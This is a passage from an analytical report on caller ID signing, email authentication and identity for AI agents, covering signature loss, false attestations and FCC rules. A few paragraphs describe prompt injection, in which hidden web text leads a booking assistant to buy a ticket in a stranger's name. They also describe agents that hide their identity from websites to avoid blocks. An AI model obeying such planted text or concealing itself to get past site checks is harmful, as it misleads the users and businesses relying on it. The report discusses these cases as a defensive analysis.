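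With these invented numbers, the break-even point is h = 20%. A shop with a large share of online sales could push h past that point by itself, so Amazon's policy matters more than the policies of a thousand small shops. Small shops may well want the extra customers.

Phone and email have milder versions of this problem. A telemarketer who signs honestly makes it easier for phone companies to label the calls, and a company that sends too much marketing mail may wish that providers didn't recognise its domain. But a mail provider has no commercial reason to refuse the clinic's appointment reminders, while Amazon has one to refuse Comet, because it runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from advertisements that Comet can skip. The agents that gain by hiding therefore include products that do what the customer asked, whereas in telecom and email the senders who gain by hiding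 are mostly those whom recipients don't want to hear from.

L measures what an operator loses by being recognised, so it shrinks if websites can spot agents that hide. Amazon eventually spotted Comet, and in September 2026 it also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which it says doesn't identify itself while browsing either. Constantin reports that Meta had already declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. If hidden agents are blocked anyway, an operator loses little by signing, and gains access to every website that admits only known agents.

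The August ruling may slow this down. Ropes & Gray advises developers that an agent is less likely to break the anti-hacking law if the user's own device contacts the website than if the company's servers do. Requests from a user's device are also among the hardest to tell apart from a person's, because they come from a home internet address and an ordinary browser. Developers who choose the legally safer design can therefore go without an ID more easily.

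## Where identity information is lost on the way

A phone company can sign every call correctly and still have many of them arrive unsigned, because some networks on the route can't carry the signature. Email and AI agents also lose identity information on the way, for partly different reasons.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a message makes k hops, each a handover from one network or program to the next, and each hop preserves the sender's identity with probability p. If the hops are independent, the share of messages that arrive with the identity intact is pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and five hops:

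0.9⁵ = 0.59

When each of five hops preserves 90% of signatures, 41% are lost along the way. For 90% to arrive, each hop would have to preserve about 98%.

Real hops preserve different shares of signatures, and the worst hop matters most. If any hop removes every signature, none survive. If four hops preserve 99% and the fifth preserves 50%, then 48% of signatures survive. Making the first four perfect would raise that to only 50%, while improving the fifth to 90% would raise it to 86%.

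It is hard to tell how many calls lose their signatures in the telephone network. In April 2025 the FCC wrote that as many as 57.2% of calls that may have been signed at the start arrive unsigned. It calculated this figure by subtracting the 42.8% of calls that arrived signed from 100%, which assumes that every call was signed at the start. The true loss must be smaller, because many companies don't sign their calls.

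### What an old network does to a signature

The token that identifies the clinic's phone company travels in the Identity header of a SIP message. Older networks mostly use time-division multiplexing (TDM) and set up calls with signalling such as SS7 instead of SIP. When a call enters one of these non-IP networks, equipment at the border translates the SIP message into the older format, which can carry the phone numbers but not the header. If the call later returns to an IP network, the equipment there builds a new SIP message from the information that remains.

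The clinic's call can therefore lose its signature on one old link, even if it starts and ends on modern networks. The patient's phone company then can't tell the call from one that nobody signed, and may label it as spam.

Congress anticipated the problem in the TRACED Act, the 2019 law behind the US signing rules. Companies had to sign calls on their IP networks by 30 June 2021. For companies that rely materially on non-IP networks, the law required the FCC to delay the duty until a method for those networks had been developed and was "reasonably available". The FCC granted them an extension with no end date. To keep it, a company has to show that it is taking part in the industry's efforts to develop such a method.

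The exemption ends when the industry's own solution is ready, which gives companies an incentive to delay it. The FCC has asked whether some companies withhold their agreement to avoid investing.

### Three ways round the gap

ATIS has nevertheless published three methods, the latest in December 2024.

| Method | How the information gets across | What it needs | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
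| In-band | Companies put some of it into the old network's own call-setup messages | An agreement between every pair of companies that connect directly | Some data doesn't fit, and many rural exchanges in Alaska lack SS7 |
| Out-of-band, multiple servers | One company posts the token on an internet server, and the next fetches it | Servers that share tokens, and a body to oversee them | The servers can see companies' calling patterns, and fetching can delay a call |
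| Out-of-band, agreed server | As above, but each connected pair of companies agrees on one server | Every company with a non-IP connection on the route | A single company that doesn't take part stops the token |

Estimates of the cost vary widely. TelcoBridges, which sells the equipment, told the FCC that a gateway device costs between $1,000 and $40,000. USTelecom, a trade association, said one of its members might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars because it could need new equipment at almost every old switch. Both may be right, since a rural company with one switch needs far less equipment than a national carrier.

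In April 2025 the FCC proposed to find that the first two methods are available and effective, and to repeal the extension. Companies would have two years after the rules took effect to finish moving to IP or adopt one of the methods. The FCC asked for more evidence on the third method.

The case for "available" rests largely on comments from December 2022 and January 2023, when TransNexus knew of about 50 companies using the out-of-band method. A method counts as "effective" if it authenticates calls when companies apply it as the standard describes. This test doesn't measure how often real routes meet the standard's conditions, such as an agreement between every pair of connected companies.

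The cable industry's trade body, NCTA, had argued that a mandate would be counterproductive because companies that had just paid for a workaround would have less reason to replace their old networks. The FCC responds that a company can avoid the workaround by completing its upgrade. It also reads the law as requiring companies to bear this cost at some point, with only the timing open to debate.

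### Losing a signature on purpose

A dishonest phone company may want its signature to be lost. It can sign every call, as the rules require, and then send the calls over an old non-IP link so that nobody downstream sees who signed them. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some signers were doing this to "launder their identity". At the time, the share of calls arriving signed had been near its 2025 low for four months. Debt collectors' and consumer groups have also told the FCC that scammers deliberately choose non-IP routes.

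TransNexus's figures can't prove that phone companies deliberately route calls over old links to remove signatures. Companies commonly pick the cheapest route for each call, and if that route includes an old link, the signature is lost whatever the company intended. TransNexus also sells software for the out-of-band method. The share of calls that it measures arriving with signatures has since passed half, even though no ban on such routing is in force. Old switches can't have disappeared that quickly, so companies must have changed their routes or begun signing more calls.

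The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (May 2026) proposes to ban companies from intentionally sending a call over a network that drops signatures if they are technically able to use one that keeps them. In 2020 the FCC declined to impose a similar rule, saying it didn't want to interfere with routing while signing was new. It now has to decide how anyone would prove intent, and asks whether to hold companies liable regardless of intent.

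A second proposal would make companies block most unsigned calls that reach them over IP, except public safety calls. Calls arriving from a TDM network would be exempt, which would give a dishonest company a reason to stop connecting over IP. The FCC acknowledges this risk and asks whether the routing ban is needed to limit it.

Under a third proposal, companies in the middle of a route would sign any call that arrives from a non-IP network before passing it on over IP. They could sign only at level C, because they didn't originate the call. Even if the clinic's phone company had signed the call at level A, the patient's phone company would see a C from a company that has never dealt with the clinic. The FCC considers this better than no signature, partly because it would help locate the gaps.

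In the May document, the FCC also proposes to repeal the hardship extension for companies that can't obtain permission to sign, and asks whether to end the only other one remaining, for small satellite companies. FCC staff found 338 claims for the first extension in the Robocall Mitigation Database, but in 272 of them the company gave a reason that belongs to a different exemption. Only nine companies claim the satellite extension. Neither repeal would affect old networks. Congress required their extension, so it falls outside the yearly review of hardship cases, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025).

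So far the FCC has adopted only an indirect measure. On 26 March 2026 it made retiring copper lines easier for companies by cutting filing requirements and simplifying applications to discontinue old services, according to an FCC news release (2026). The order also lets the FCC override state rules that would make a company maintain an old network after the FCC has agreed to its closure. It doesn't require anyone to upgrade. The April 2025 proposal was still pending in May 2026, and the FCC doesn't appear to have adopted it or the May proposals since.

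### Forwarded mail and mailing lists

Email loses identity information even when every server involved is modern. Suppose a patient has an old university address at alumni.example, which forwards everything to a mailbox at mail.example. The clinic sends a reminder to the old address:

1. The clinic's server delivers the message to alumni.example. The server is on the clinic's SPF list, so SPF passes.
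2. The university's server sends the message on to mail.example, leaving the clinic's address on the envelope.
3. The receiver at mail.example looks up the clinic's SPF list. It doesn't find the university's server there, so SPF fails.

The clinic can't solve this by listing every forwarder, because patients choose their own and the clinic doesn't know which ones they use. The reminder still passes DMARC if its DKIM signature stays valid, which it does as long as the university changes nothing that the signature covers.

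Mailing lists often change the messages they forward. If a doctor at the clinic writes to a list for cardiologists, the list's software might add "[Cardiology]" to the subject and a footer with an unsubscribe link. Each member's mail provider then hashes the altered message, gets a different result from the one the clinic signed, and records a DKIM failure. SPF can't help either, because the mail now comes from the list's server. The message therefore fails DMARC, even though the doctor wrote it.

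### Why ARC didn't repair it

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an experiment in letting each intermediary record and sign the results of its authentication checks. The cardiology list would check the doctor's message on arrival and record that DKIM had passed for clinic.example. It would then make its changes, sign the new version, and add a seal over the record. A member's provider could verify the seal and accept the message despite the DMARC failure.

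But a scammer can also run a mailing list, forge a message from the clinic, record that it passed every check, and seal that false record with a valid signature. A provider therefore has to know which intermediaries to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that people tried for ten years to build a reputation system for this at internet scale, and nobody succeeded. Early adopters relied on hand-made lists of trusted intermediaries, which worked between organisations that knew each other but couldn't cover the huge and changing set of forwarders.

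Another weakness of ARC was that its record showed who had handled a message but not what they had changed. If the list had replaced the doctor's whole text with an advertisement instead of adding a footer, the chain would have looked just as valid. Providers also made different decisions about how many intermediaries to accept and what to do with a broken chain.

Adams and Levine recommend that operators stop deploying ARC across the internet and that the IETF mark it as historic. They would still allow it inside a single organisation, where it worked because the operator already trusted its own servers. Blank, who helped write the ARC specification, was comfortable with retiring ARC before a successor was published (*Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*, a 2026 message to the working group's mailing list). The working group took up the draft on 22 April 2026, according to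 the IETF's *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026), but ARC's status will change only if the IETF approves the draft.

### What DKIM2 would do instead

In the proposed successor, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), any server that alters a message attaches a "recipe" for undoing the alteration. For the cardiology list, the recipe would restore the old subject line and copy the body without its last few lines.

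The member's provider uses the recipe to recover the doctor's original message, then checks the clinic's signature on it. It can then see that the clinic signed everything except the subject tag and the footer. Under ARC, the provider had to trust the list's record that the original had passed authentication.

Each server that forwards the message also adds its own signature, which covers the envelope sender and recipient addresses it used. These signatures form a chain of custody from the author to the reader. The chain also helps against replay, in which a spammer obtains one validly signed message and sends copies to millions of people. Ordinary DKIM doesn't cover the envelope, so every copy passes the check. With DKIM2, a provider can notice that the signed recipient isn't the person who received the copy.

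A DKIM2 recipe can show that a forwarder added a link, but not whether the link is safe. Providers would still have to judge that and keep track of which forwarders make harmful changes. Forwarders would also have to install the new software. The specification was in its tenth draft on 1 November 2026 and isn't yet a standard.

### Where agents lose their identity

An AI agent's identity can disappear at several points between the person who gave the instruction and the website that acts on it.

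Web Bot Auth puts its signature in the header lines of a web request. When an agent works by moving the mouse and typing in somebody's ordinary browser, the browser writes those lines, so nothing in the request identifies the agent. The website receives what looks like a normal visit from the logged-in customer. A company that makes its own browser, as Perplexity does, could add a signature but may not want to.

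Web servers generally ignore header lines they don't recognise, so a website that doesn't check signatures treats a signed request like an unsigned one. If the server doesn't store the signature either, nobody can check it if a dispute arises later.

**Shared service accounts.** A service account is a login for software rather than a person. If a travel firm's twenty agents share one, the railway's records show a single customer. The firm may be able to work out which agent bought a ticket, but only if it keeps its own logs.

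**Tool gateways.** Many companies route their agents' requests through a gateway, a program that holds the passwords for outside services and contacts those services for the agents. The gateway ends the agent's connection and opens a new one under its own name. Unless someone has configured it to pass the agent's identity along, that information is lost, much as caller identity information is lost in the equipment at the edge of an old telephone network.

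**Agents that delegate to other agents.** Suppose the traveller's assistant asks a planning agent to find a train ticket under £80, and the planning agent uses a booking agent. A different company runs each of the three agents.

| Handover | Who signs | What the recipient can verify about the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | The traveller logs in and approves the purchase | This account allowed a ticket under £80 |
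| Assistant to planner | assistant.example | Nothing; the name and the limit are just text in the message |
| Planner to booker | planner.example | Nothing; the message gives a name, a train and a price of £74 |
| Booker to railway | booker.example, using its service account | Nothing; the name is in the passenger field, where anyone could have typed it |

The proof of who the principal is gets lost at the second handover, when the assistant describes the traveller's permission instead of passing on evidence of it. The assistant has good reason not to hand over its own credential, because the planner could then pose as the assistant. The £80 limit is lost one step later, so if the planner had misread it as £800, neither the booker nor the railway could have noticed.

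This is worse than the telephone case in one respect. A call that crosses an old network arrives with no signature, so the recipient at least knows that something is missing. The railway receives a valid signature from a real company with an account in good standing, and nothing in the request shows that the booker was acting for someone else.

The OAuth token exchange standard offers a partial remedy. At each handover, the next agent would obtain a new token that still names the traveller and lists the agents so far. The railway would receive something like this, with the current agent first:

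```
{ "sub": "traveller-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "booker.example",
    "act": { "sub": "planner.example",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" } } } }
```

The issuer could also copy the £80 limit into each new token and refuse any request to raise it. But all three companies have to use an issuer that the railway trusts. The standard also treats the earlier agents in the list as background information, so the railway isn't supposed to base its decision on them. If each of the three handovers after the traveller's login preserved the traveller's identity nine times out of ten, 73% of requests would arrive with it. With ten handovers, 35% would.

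### Which gaps are easier to close

Several of these losses should be easier to fix than the ones in telephony, where a company may have to replace equipment at every switch. A gateway can forward a signed token as a few extra lines of text. An administrator can give each of the twenty agents its own login in an afternoon. A firm that filters traffic for many websites could start checking signatures for all of them with one update, although the websites' software would still need to receive and record the result.

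Agents in ordinary browsers are a harder case because the obstacle is mostly that their operators fear being blocked, and making signing easier doesn't remove that fear.

Chains of agents from different companies are probably the hardest case. ARC failed for email because a receiver could verify every signature in a chain but could not tell which signers to believe. A railway that receives a token listing three unfamiliar agents would have the same problem. In the closest equivalent to DKIM2's approach, the traveller would sign the original instruction, and every agent would pass it on unchanged alongside its own request. The railway could then compare the order with what the traveller asked for, without trusting the planner's account of it. However, the railway would need a way to check the traveller's key, and every agent in the chain would learn what the traveller had signed.

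## What a valid signature does not prove

A phone call can reach the recipient with its signature intact and still be a scam, and so can an email that passes DMARC or a web request signed by an AI agent's operator. For phone calls, published figures indicate that recipients should infer little from a valid signature.

### How much an A is worth

TransNexus classified 3.2% of all calls as robocalls in August 2026. The rate was 1.6% for calls signed at level A, where the phone company vouches for the number. It was 3.8% for calls signed at level B and 7.8% for those at level C.

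These rates are easier to use as odds. A rate of 3.2% means 3.2 robocalls for every 96.8 other calls, and a rate of 1.6% means 1.6 for every 98.4. Dividing the second by the first gives the factor by which an A should change a receiver's estimate:

(1.6 / 98.4) ÷ (3.2 / 96.8) = 0.49

So an A roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall. For the last column of the table, suppose the patient's phone company already puts the chance of a robocall at 50% because of complaints about the number.

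| Level | Robocalls at this level | Multiplies the odds by | A 50% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6% | 0.49 | 33% |
| B | 3.8% | 1.2 | 54% |
| C | 7.8% | 2.6 | 72% |

Even with an A, the suspicious call has a one-in-three chance of being a robocall. The calculation treats the level and the complaints as independent evidence, which gives the A more weight than it may deserve. If a phone company gives every caller an A, the A adds no information beyond the complaints.

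TransNexus doesn't say whether "all calls" includes unsigned ones. Among calls with a known level, the overall rate is about 2.9%, and an A would then multiply the odds by 0.54, which is hardly different. A bigger limitation is that a robocall isn't necessarily a scam. *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that pharmacies and schools make robocalls too, and a fraudster who calls people personally isn't making robocalls. The table shows how well the levels separate automated calls from other calls, but they may be better or worse at separating fraudulent calls from legitimate ones.

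The FCC quotes Numeracle, a company that verifies business callers, as saying that 48% of illegal calls have an A. This doesn't mean that 48% of calls with an A are illegal. To tell whether a call with an A is more or less likely to be illegal than the average call, we also need the share of all calls in the same data that have an A. Suppose that 100 calls in a batch of 10,000 are illegal and 48 of those have an A. If 3,380 calls in the whole batch have an A, the same share as in TransNexus' data, then 1.4% of them are illegal, compared with 1% of all calls. If 6,000 have an A, only 0.8% of them are illegal.

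### Companies that vouch for anyone

TransNexus also ranks signing companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. In August, the ten companies with the highest shares gave 71% of their calls an A and 27% a C. Across all companies, 47.5% of calls arrived with a known level and 33.8% arrived with an A, so As also made up 71% of the calls with a known level. The ten worst signers therefore give As at about the same rate as signers overall, and a receiver can't identify them from the letter alone.

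The ten companies' share of A-level attestations was 83.7% in TransNexus' February figures and has since fallen. The ten may not be the same companies each month, so the fall doesn't show that any of them became more careful.

An A from one of these companies isn't necessarily false, because a robocaller can have a right to its number. But any A on a call from an invalid number is wrong, because nobody can have a right to a number that no phone company has assigned. According to TNS figures that the FCC cites, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, and other carriers gave one to 57%. TNS (2026) reported a rate of about 1.6% for the first half of 2026, without separating large carriers from small ones or explaining why it was lower than in 2025. It also found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls had an A.

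The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. The FCC reports that more than half had an A or B attestation. That figure overstates the number of false attestations, because a B means only that the phone company knows its customer, which can be true even when the call is spoofed.

The best-known false A-level attestations were on 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The phone company, Lingo Telecom, relied on its customer's statement that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to verify its customers' information more thoroughly, according to the Congressional Research Service.

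Phone companies have a financial reason not to check their customers. Numeracle told the FCC that these companies earn money from the volume of calls, "not traffic integrity". ZipDX, a firm that analyses illegal calls, complained that some signers accept "any customer that pays their bill". The ATIS standard also lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and warns only that a company's reputation may depend on how carefully it decides.

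The FCC's May 2026 notice is inconsistent about the cause of improper attestations. It first names a lack of specific rules as the "primary cause", and then dishonest phone companies as the "main driver". Clearer rules would help a careless company but not deter one that knowingly serves scammers. There is some evidence for both explanations. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, which points to a small group of bad companies. But TNS found A-level attestations on invalid numbers at some of the largest carriers too.

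Sometimes the wrong company signs a call. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises what investigators found when tracing suspected illegal calls back towards their source. In about 1,000 cases, a company further along the route had added an A or a B, although only the company that puts a call onto the IP network may do so. In some cases, the signing company wasn't on the route. Only about 75 cases combined a spoofed number with an A, which would fit with scammers mostly using numbers they have a right to use.

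### Genuine As for dishonest callers

A scammer can get an A-level attestation without anyone breaking the rules. If the scammer opens an account and rents phone numbers, the phone company knows its customer and has assigned the numbers itself, so the calls qualify. When complaints build up, the scammer drops those numbers and rents others, as Peterson and colleagues foresaw in 2014. The FCC (2025) confirmed in December that robocallers were evading caller ID authentication by exploiting the growing number of VoIP companies with access to phone numbers.

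SIM boxes produce a similar result on mobile networks. A SIM box places calls through many SIM cards, so each call seems to come from an ordinary mobile phone. The carrier recognises the SIM card and gives the call an A-level attestation. If the call displays the SIM card's own number, the caller ID is accurate and the carrier is wrong only about what sort of customer it has, although TNS describes this as bypassing STIR/SHAKEN's checks. Haraburda, a product manager at TNS, suggests that carriers look for rapid switching between SIM cards and sudden jumps in traffic, which the signature on a single call can't reveal.

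A scammer who hacks an honest customer's account is trusted as that customer. About 45 of the cases that investigators traced in 2025 involved spoofed calls with an A-level attestation from a hacked calling platform. The phone company may have vetted the platform's owner properly, but it could not tell from the login that somebody else was now using the account.

Even an accurate number can appear beside a false name. Numeracle calls CNAM, the older service that supplies callers' names, unauthenticated and easily spoofed, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. Phone companies are introducing an extension called Rich Call Data that lets them sign a caller's name, logo and reason for calling. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, two trade groups, expect this to help people decide whether to answer, but only if the originating company has vetted the caller. Proper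 vetting would stop a fraudster from calling under the clinic's name, but it might not stop one who registers a company with a reassuring name. The stated reason for the call can also be untrue.

### Email that passes every check

A scammer who can't send mail as clinic.example can register clinic-bookings.example, set up SPF and DKIM for it, and publish a DMARC policy of reject. Every message then passes authentication. The receiver correctly verifies that the mail came from clinic-bookings.example, but a patient may think that domain belongs to the clinic. Other lookalike domains replace a letter with a digit, or with a similar letter from another alphabet.

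The scammer may not need a convincing domain, because DMARC doesn't check the display name beside the address. If the patient's mail program shows "Riverside Clinic" and hides the address, the patient has to tap the name to see it.

Cloudflare reported in its 2023 *Phishing Threats Report* that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. The figure is less striking than it sounds because it includes messages that passed only SPF or DKIM, and a scammer can pass both for attacker.example while showing the clinic's address. Still, a mail provider that treated any pass as a sign of good mail would have let most of these messages through.

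In *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) found ways to deceive readers even about the domain, by exploiting disagreements between the programs that handle a message. For example, the receiving server might check one address while the reader's mail program displays another. They tested 18 kinds of attack against ten mail providers and 19 mail programs, all of which were vulnerable to at least some. They reported the flaws to the companies, so the results may not hold for today's mail systems, but they show that a correct check isn't enough if the program that displays the message reads it differently.

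Hijacked mailboxes are harder to fix because nothing about the sender's address is false. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) analysed 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organisations to find attacks in which someone took over an employee's account and used it to trick colleagues and outside contacts. About one in seven of the randomly chosen organisations had suffered such an attack within seven months. If an attacker takes over a doctor's mailbox, the clinic's own server sends and signs the attacker's mail, so the mail passes DMARC however strict the policy is.

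### Accurate caller ID or fewer illegal calls

Whether cases like these count as failures of STIR/SHAKEN depends on what it is supposed to achieve. Congress requires the FCC to assess the system every three years. In the first report, in December 2022, FCC staff measured how well it authenticated caller ID information and found it effective. They considered measuring its effect on illegal calls instead, but decided that this would be an unfair test because the system is only one part of a larger campaign. In August 2025, FCC staff asked whether to use the same measure for the second report.

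Thirteen organisations and individuals responded, according to TransNexus. Eight said that older networks were undermining the system, and five complained about improper A attestations. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance said that illegal calls remained persistently high and asked the FCC to consider the real-world effect on them. In *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025), the VON Coalition, a group of internet calling companies, argued against judging any single tool in isolation and said that nobody could fully judge STIR/SHAKEN until every network could carry the signatures.

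The second report was published on 19 December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it found the system effective at authenticating caller ID when companies implement it as designed, but noted concerns that they don't do so consistently or everywhere. The finding therefore uses the narrower measure of whether the system authenticates caller ID.

The condition "when companies implement it as designed" excludes many of the problems. An improper A counts as bad implementation, so no number of improper As could show that the technology is ineffective. Yet they also fail by the narrow yardstick, because the patient's phone company receives a false statement about the caller's right to the number. The two yardsticks give different results for rented numbers and SIM boxes, where the caller ID can be accurate and the call illegal.

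The system's defenders have a good argument in those cases. STIR/SHAKEN examines only a call's routing data, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so it can't determine whether the call is a scam or whether an AI will be speaking. Even INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, which ask for the broader measure, accept that the system provides no information about the nature of the call.

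But phone companies and phone makers treat an A as more than a statement about a number. Calls with an A are more likely to get through, and some phones show a tick beside them. The more these companies favor calls with an A, the more a scammer gains by getting one, and the weaker the A becomes as evidence. Trusty (2026) warned in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* that uneven adherence to the system was undermining consumers' trust in verified calls.

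It is also hard to judge STIR/SHAKEN by the total number of robocalls. The Congressional Research Service says STIR/SHAKEN is credited with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but that its effect on the total is difficult to isolate because call volumes vary over time. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, including legal ones. That number could rise because scammers found a way round the signatures, or because more pharmacies began sending reminders. The share of spoofed calls that receive an A attestation would be a better measure of whether the signatures are accurate, and it requires no assumption about what the total would otherwise have been.

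### Agents with valid, borrowed and missing IDs

AI agents add a way to misuse a valid identity without stealing anything. Suppose the traveller's assistant reads a web page about stations in London that contains hidden text instructing it to book the ticket in a stranger's name. If the assistant obeys, it signs the order as usual, and the railway finds a current signature from assistant.example and a matching key. This resembles the hacked calling platform, except that the attacker used text on a web page instead of a stolen password or key.

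The agent may also be working as its user wants. A ticket tout could use the same assistant to buy up cheap seats, or a thief could use it to pay with a stolen card. Web Bot Auth does not identify the user, so these orders look like everyone else's. The operator may know little more about the thief than an email address. It is in much the same position as a phone company that has vetted a reseller but not the reseller's customers. A railway that trusts the operator is relying on whatever checks the operator makes on its users.

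Other attackers have no operator to identify. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and send requests without an ID. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

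Resold access can lead an investigator to the wrong person. If the buyer uses an AI company's own agent through somebody else's account, any signature on the requests is genuine, but the company's records point to the account holder. If the buyer takes only the model's output and sends requests with separate software, the requests may carry no ID.

The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Against these attackers, then, a website gains more from fixing its own weaknesses than from checking IDs.

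### What reputation, certification and limits can add

The name of the company that signed a call can be much better evidence of whether it is a robocall than the attestation level. In August, 69% of the C-level calls from the ten worst signers were robocalls, against 7.8% of all C-level calls. This comparison overstates how useful a signer's reputation is, because TransNexus chose the ten after counting their robocalls, while a receiver has to judge calls by the previous month's record.

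TransNexus notes that the SHAKEN standard was designed to let receivers build such records. ZipDX also recommends building them, while Numeracle complains that analytics software often ignores the signed data. Records don't help with newcomers, though, and investigators came across 30 or more new phone companies a month in 2025. Some companies had registered under stolen identities, which could let them start with someone else's good reputation.

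An agent operator's reputation is an average over all its users. Suppose one order in 1,000 from assistant.example is fraudulent, against one in 50 from unknown agents. The railway has good reason to trust assistant.example more, but it can't tell which order is fraudulent, and blocking the operator would reject 999 legitimate orders for every fraudulent one. With instance IDs, the railway could block a single session. To recognise the same thief in the next session, it would need an identifier that stays with the user, which honest travellers may not want.

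Certification could help with hijacking if an auditor tests how well an agent resists hidden instructions. But even if an agent resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Certifying the agent also doesn't establish whether the person using it is honest.

Limits on authority reduce the damage even when nobody notices that something is wrong. If the traveller has authorised one ticket under £80, a hijacked assistant can't buy a first-class season ticket. But a limit of £80 per ticket, with no limit on the number, would let it buy ten tickets for £800. The railway or the payment company also has to enforce the limit, since a hijacked assistant may ignore its own rules. Even then, the attacker can still do harm within the limit, for instance by having the assistant buy a £79 ticket for the wrong day.

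A thief who uses an agent sets the agent's limits to allow the theft, so the railway still needs to check what it would check for a human buyer, such as whether the card is stolen and how many seats one customer has bought.

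## Mandates from regulators and from dominant receivers

US phone companies sign calls largely because the law requires it. Many domain owners publish DMARC records because Gmail and Yahoo would otherwise reject their mail. Both requirements quickly increased the number of signed calls and published records, but they did less to stop forgery and fraud.

### The TRACED Act and its exceptions

The TRACED Act of 2019 set the deadline of 30 June 2021 for signing calls on IP networks. It allowed extensions for undue hardship and for the old networks described earlier. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a company with an extension had to run a programme against robocalls in the meantime.

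Small companies initially had until June 2023 to comply. The FCC then found that small companies without their own network facilities were a likely source of illegal robocalls, and cut their extension by a year. It had given extra time to some of the companies whose calls most needed checking. Anyone writing rules for AI agents would face the same difficulty, since the smallest operators have the best case for relief and a fraudster can easily pose as a small operator.

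The rules for companies in the middle of a call's route had a different flaw. In 2020 the FCC let these companies either sign the unsigned calls they received or cooperate with investigators tracing illegal calls. It then required every company to cooperate anyway, so a company in the middle could decline to sign without taking on any extra duty. In 2022 the FCC adopted a signing requirement for gateway companies, which receive calls from abroad. In 2023 it partly closed the remaining gap by requiring the first company in the middle to sign any unsigned call that comes directly from the originating company.

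A legal mandate can also slow the adoption of newer versions of a standard. The FCC's first order required companies to follow, at a minimum, the versions of the technical standards current on 31 March 2020. Later orders set the minimum as the versions in force at each group's own deadline, so two companies on the same call route can lawfully follow different versions. The FCC is now asking whether everyone should have to use the latest versions.

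### Whose name is on the signature

For several years, a phone company could meet its duty to sign calls by having a contractor sign them with the contractor's certificate. Suppose the contractor is a transit company, which carries calls for others, and it signs for forty small phone companies. Each sends it 10,000 calls, and one of them sends 8,000 robocalls. Anyone ranking signers by their record sees one company with a robocall rate of 2%. If the forty sign with their own certificates, one has a rate of 80% and the other thirty-nine have clean records.

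TransNexus made this argument to the FCC, saying that such arrangements let bad actors hide robocalls among other companies' calls. USTelecom replied that some small companies couldn't afford to sign without outside help. In November 2024 the FCC adopted a compromise, the own-certificate rule described earlier, which still lets contractors run the software. The rule took effect on 18 September 2025.

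Companies responded to the deadline. A little over 100 joined the signing system in 2024, according to the STI-GA, and more than 550 joined in 2025, most of them between June and the end of September. The smallest companies pay $450 for 2026, so the fee alone is unlikely to have kept them out before.

This succeeded in one respect, with the immediate benefit that receivers could see which company had vouched for a call. They still had to decide whether to act on that information. The change didn't add any signed calls, since a company that swaps its contractor's certificate for its own is signing calls that were already signed. By TransNexus' count, the share of calls arriving signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025.

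### The caller-name proposal

In October 2025, the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* proposed requiring phone companies to send a verified caller name whenever they tell a customer's handset that a call has an A-level attestation. The company that originated the call would have to check the name first. The FCC also wants consumers to know when a call comes from abroad.

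If the originating company checks properly, this would deal with the fraudster who rents a number legitimately and types the clinic's name into the display field. ACA International, a debt collectors' trade group, told the FCC that dishonest companies might ignore fake information or even agree to include it. TNS wants the FCC to fix improper A-level attestations before using A-level attestation to trigger anything else.

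Another weakness of the trigger is that the duty applies only if the recipient's phone company chooses to pass on the A. A company that finds names expensive could comply by removing the tick from its customers' screens, which would leave consumers knowing less than they do now. Removing an unreliable tick might still be an improvement, but it isn't the FCC's aim.

### From signatures to business partners

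In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules about which companies may do business with one another. The law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Proposes Significant Expansion of Know-Your-Upstream Provider and STIR/SHAKEN Requirements* (2026) called the added oversight of call signing a "significant shift" from the FCC's earlier role.

An upstream provider is the company that hands over a call. Phone companies already have to take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure that an upstream provider isn't sending them a high volume of illegal traffic, but each decides for itself what steps to take. The FCC would remove the words about high volume, so that the duty covers every illegal call, and set minimum steps. Suppose a new reseller wants a carrier to accept its calls:

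1. The carrier collects the reseller's legal name, any names it used in the past three years, its bank details, and a real business address, which can't be a P.O. box or a virtual office. It also asks who owns 10% or more, and whether regulators or prosecutors have investigated the company or its leaders in the past five years.
2. It reviews whether the reseller complies with the FCC's rules, including the duty to be in the Robocall Mitigation Database.
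3. It verifies the information.
4. It monitors the reseller after accepting its calls.
5. It refuses or ends service if the reseller is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

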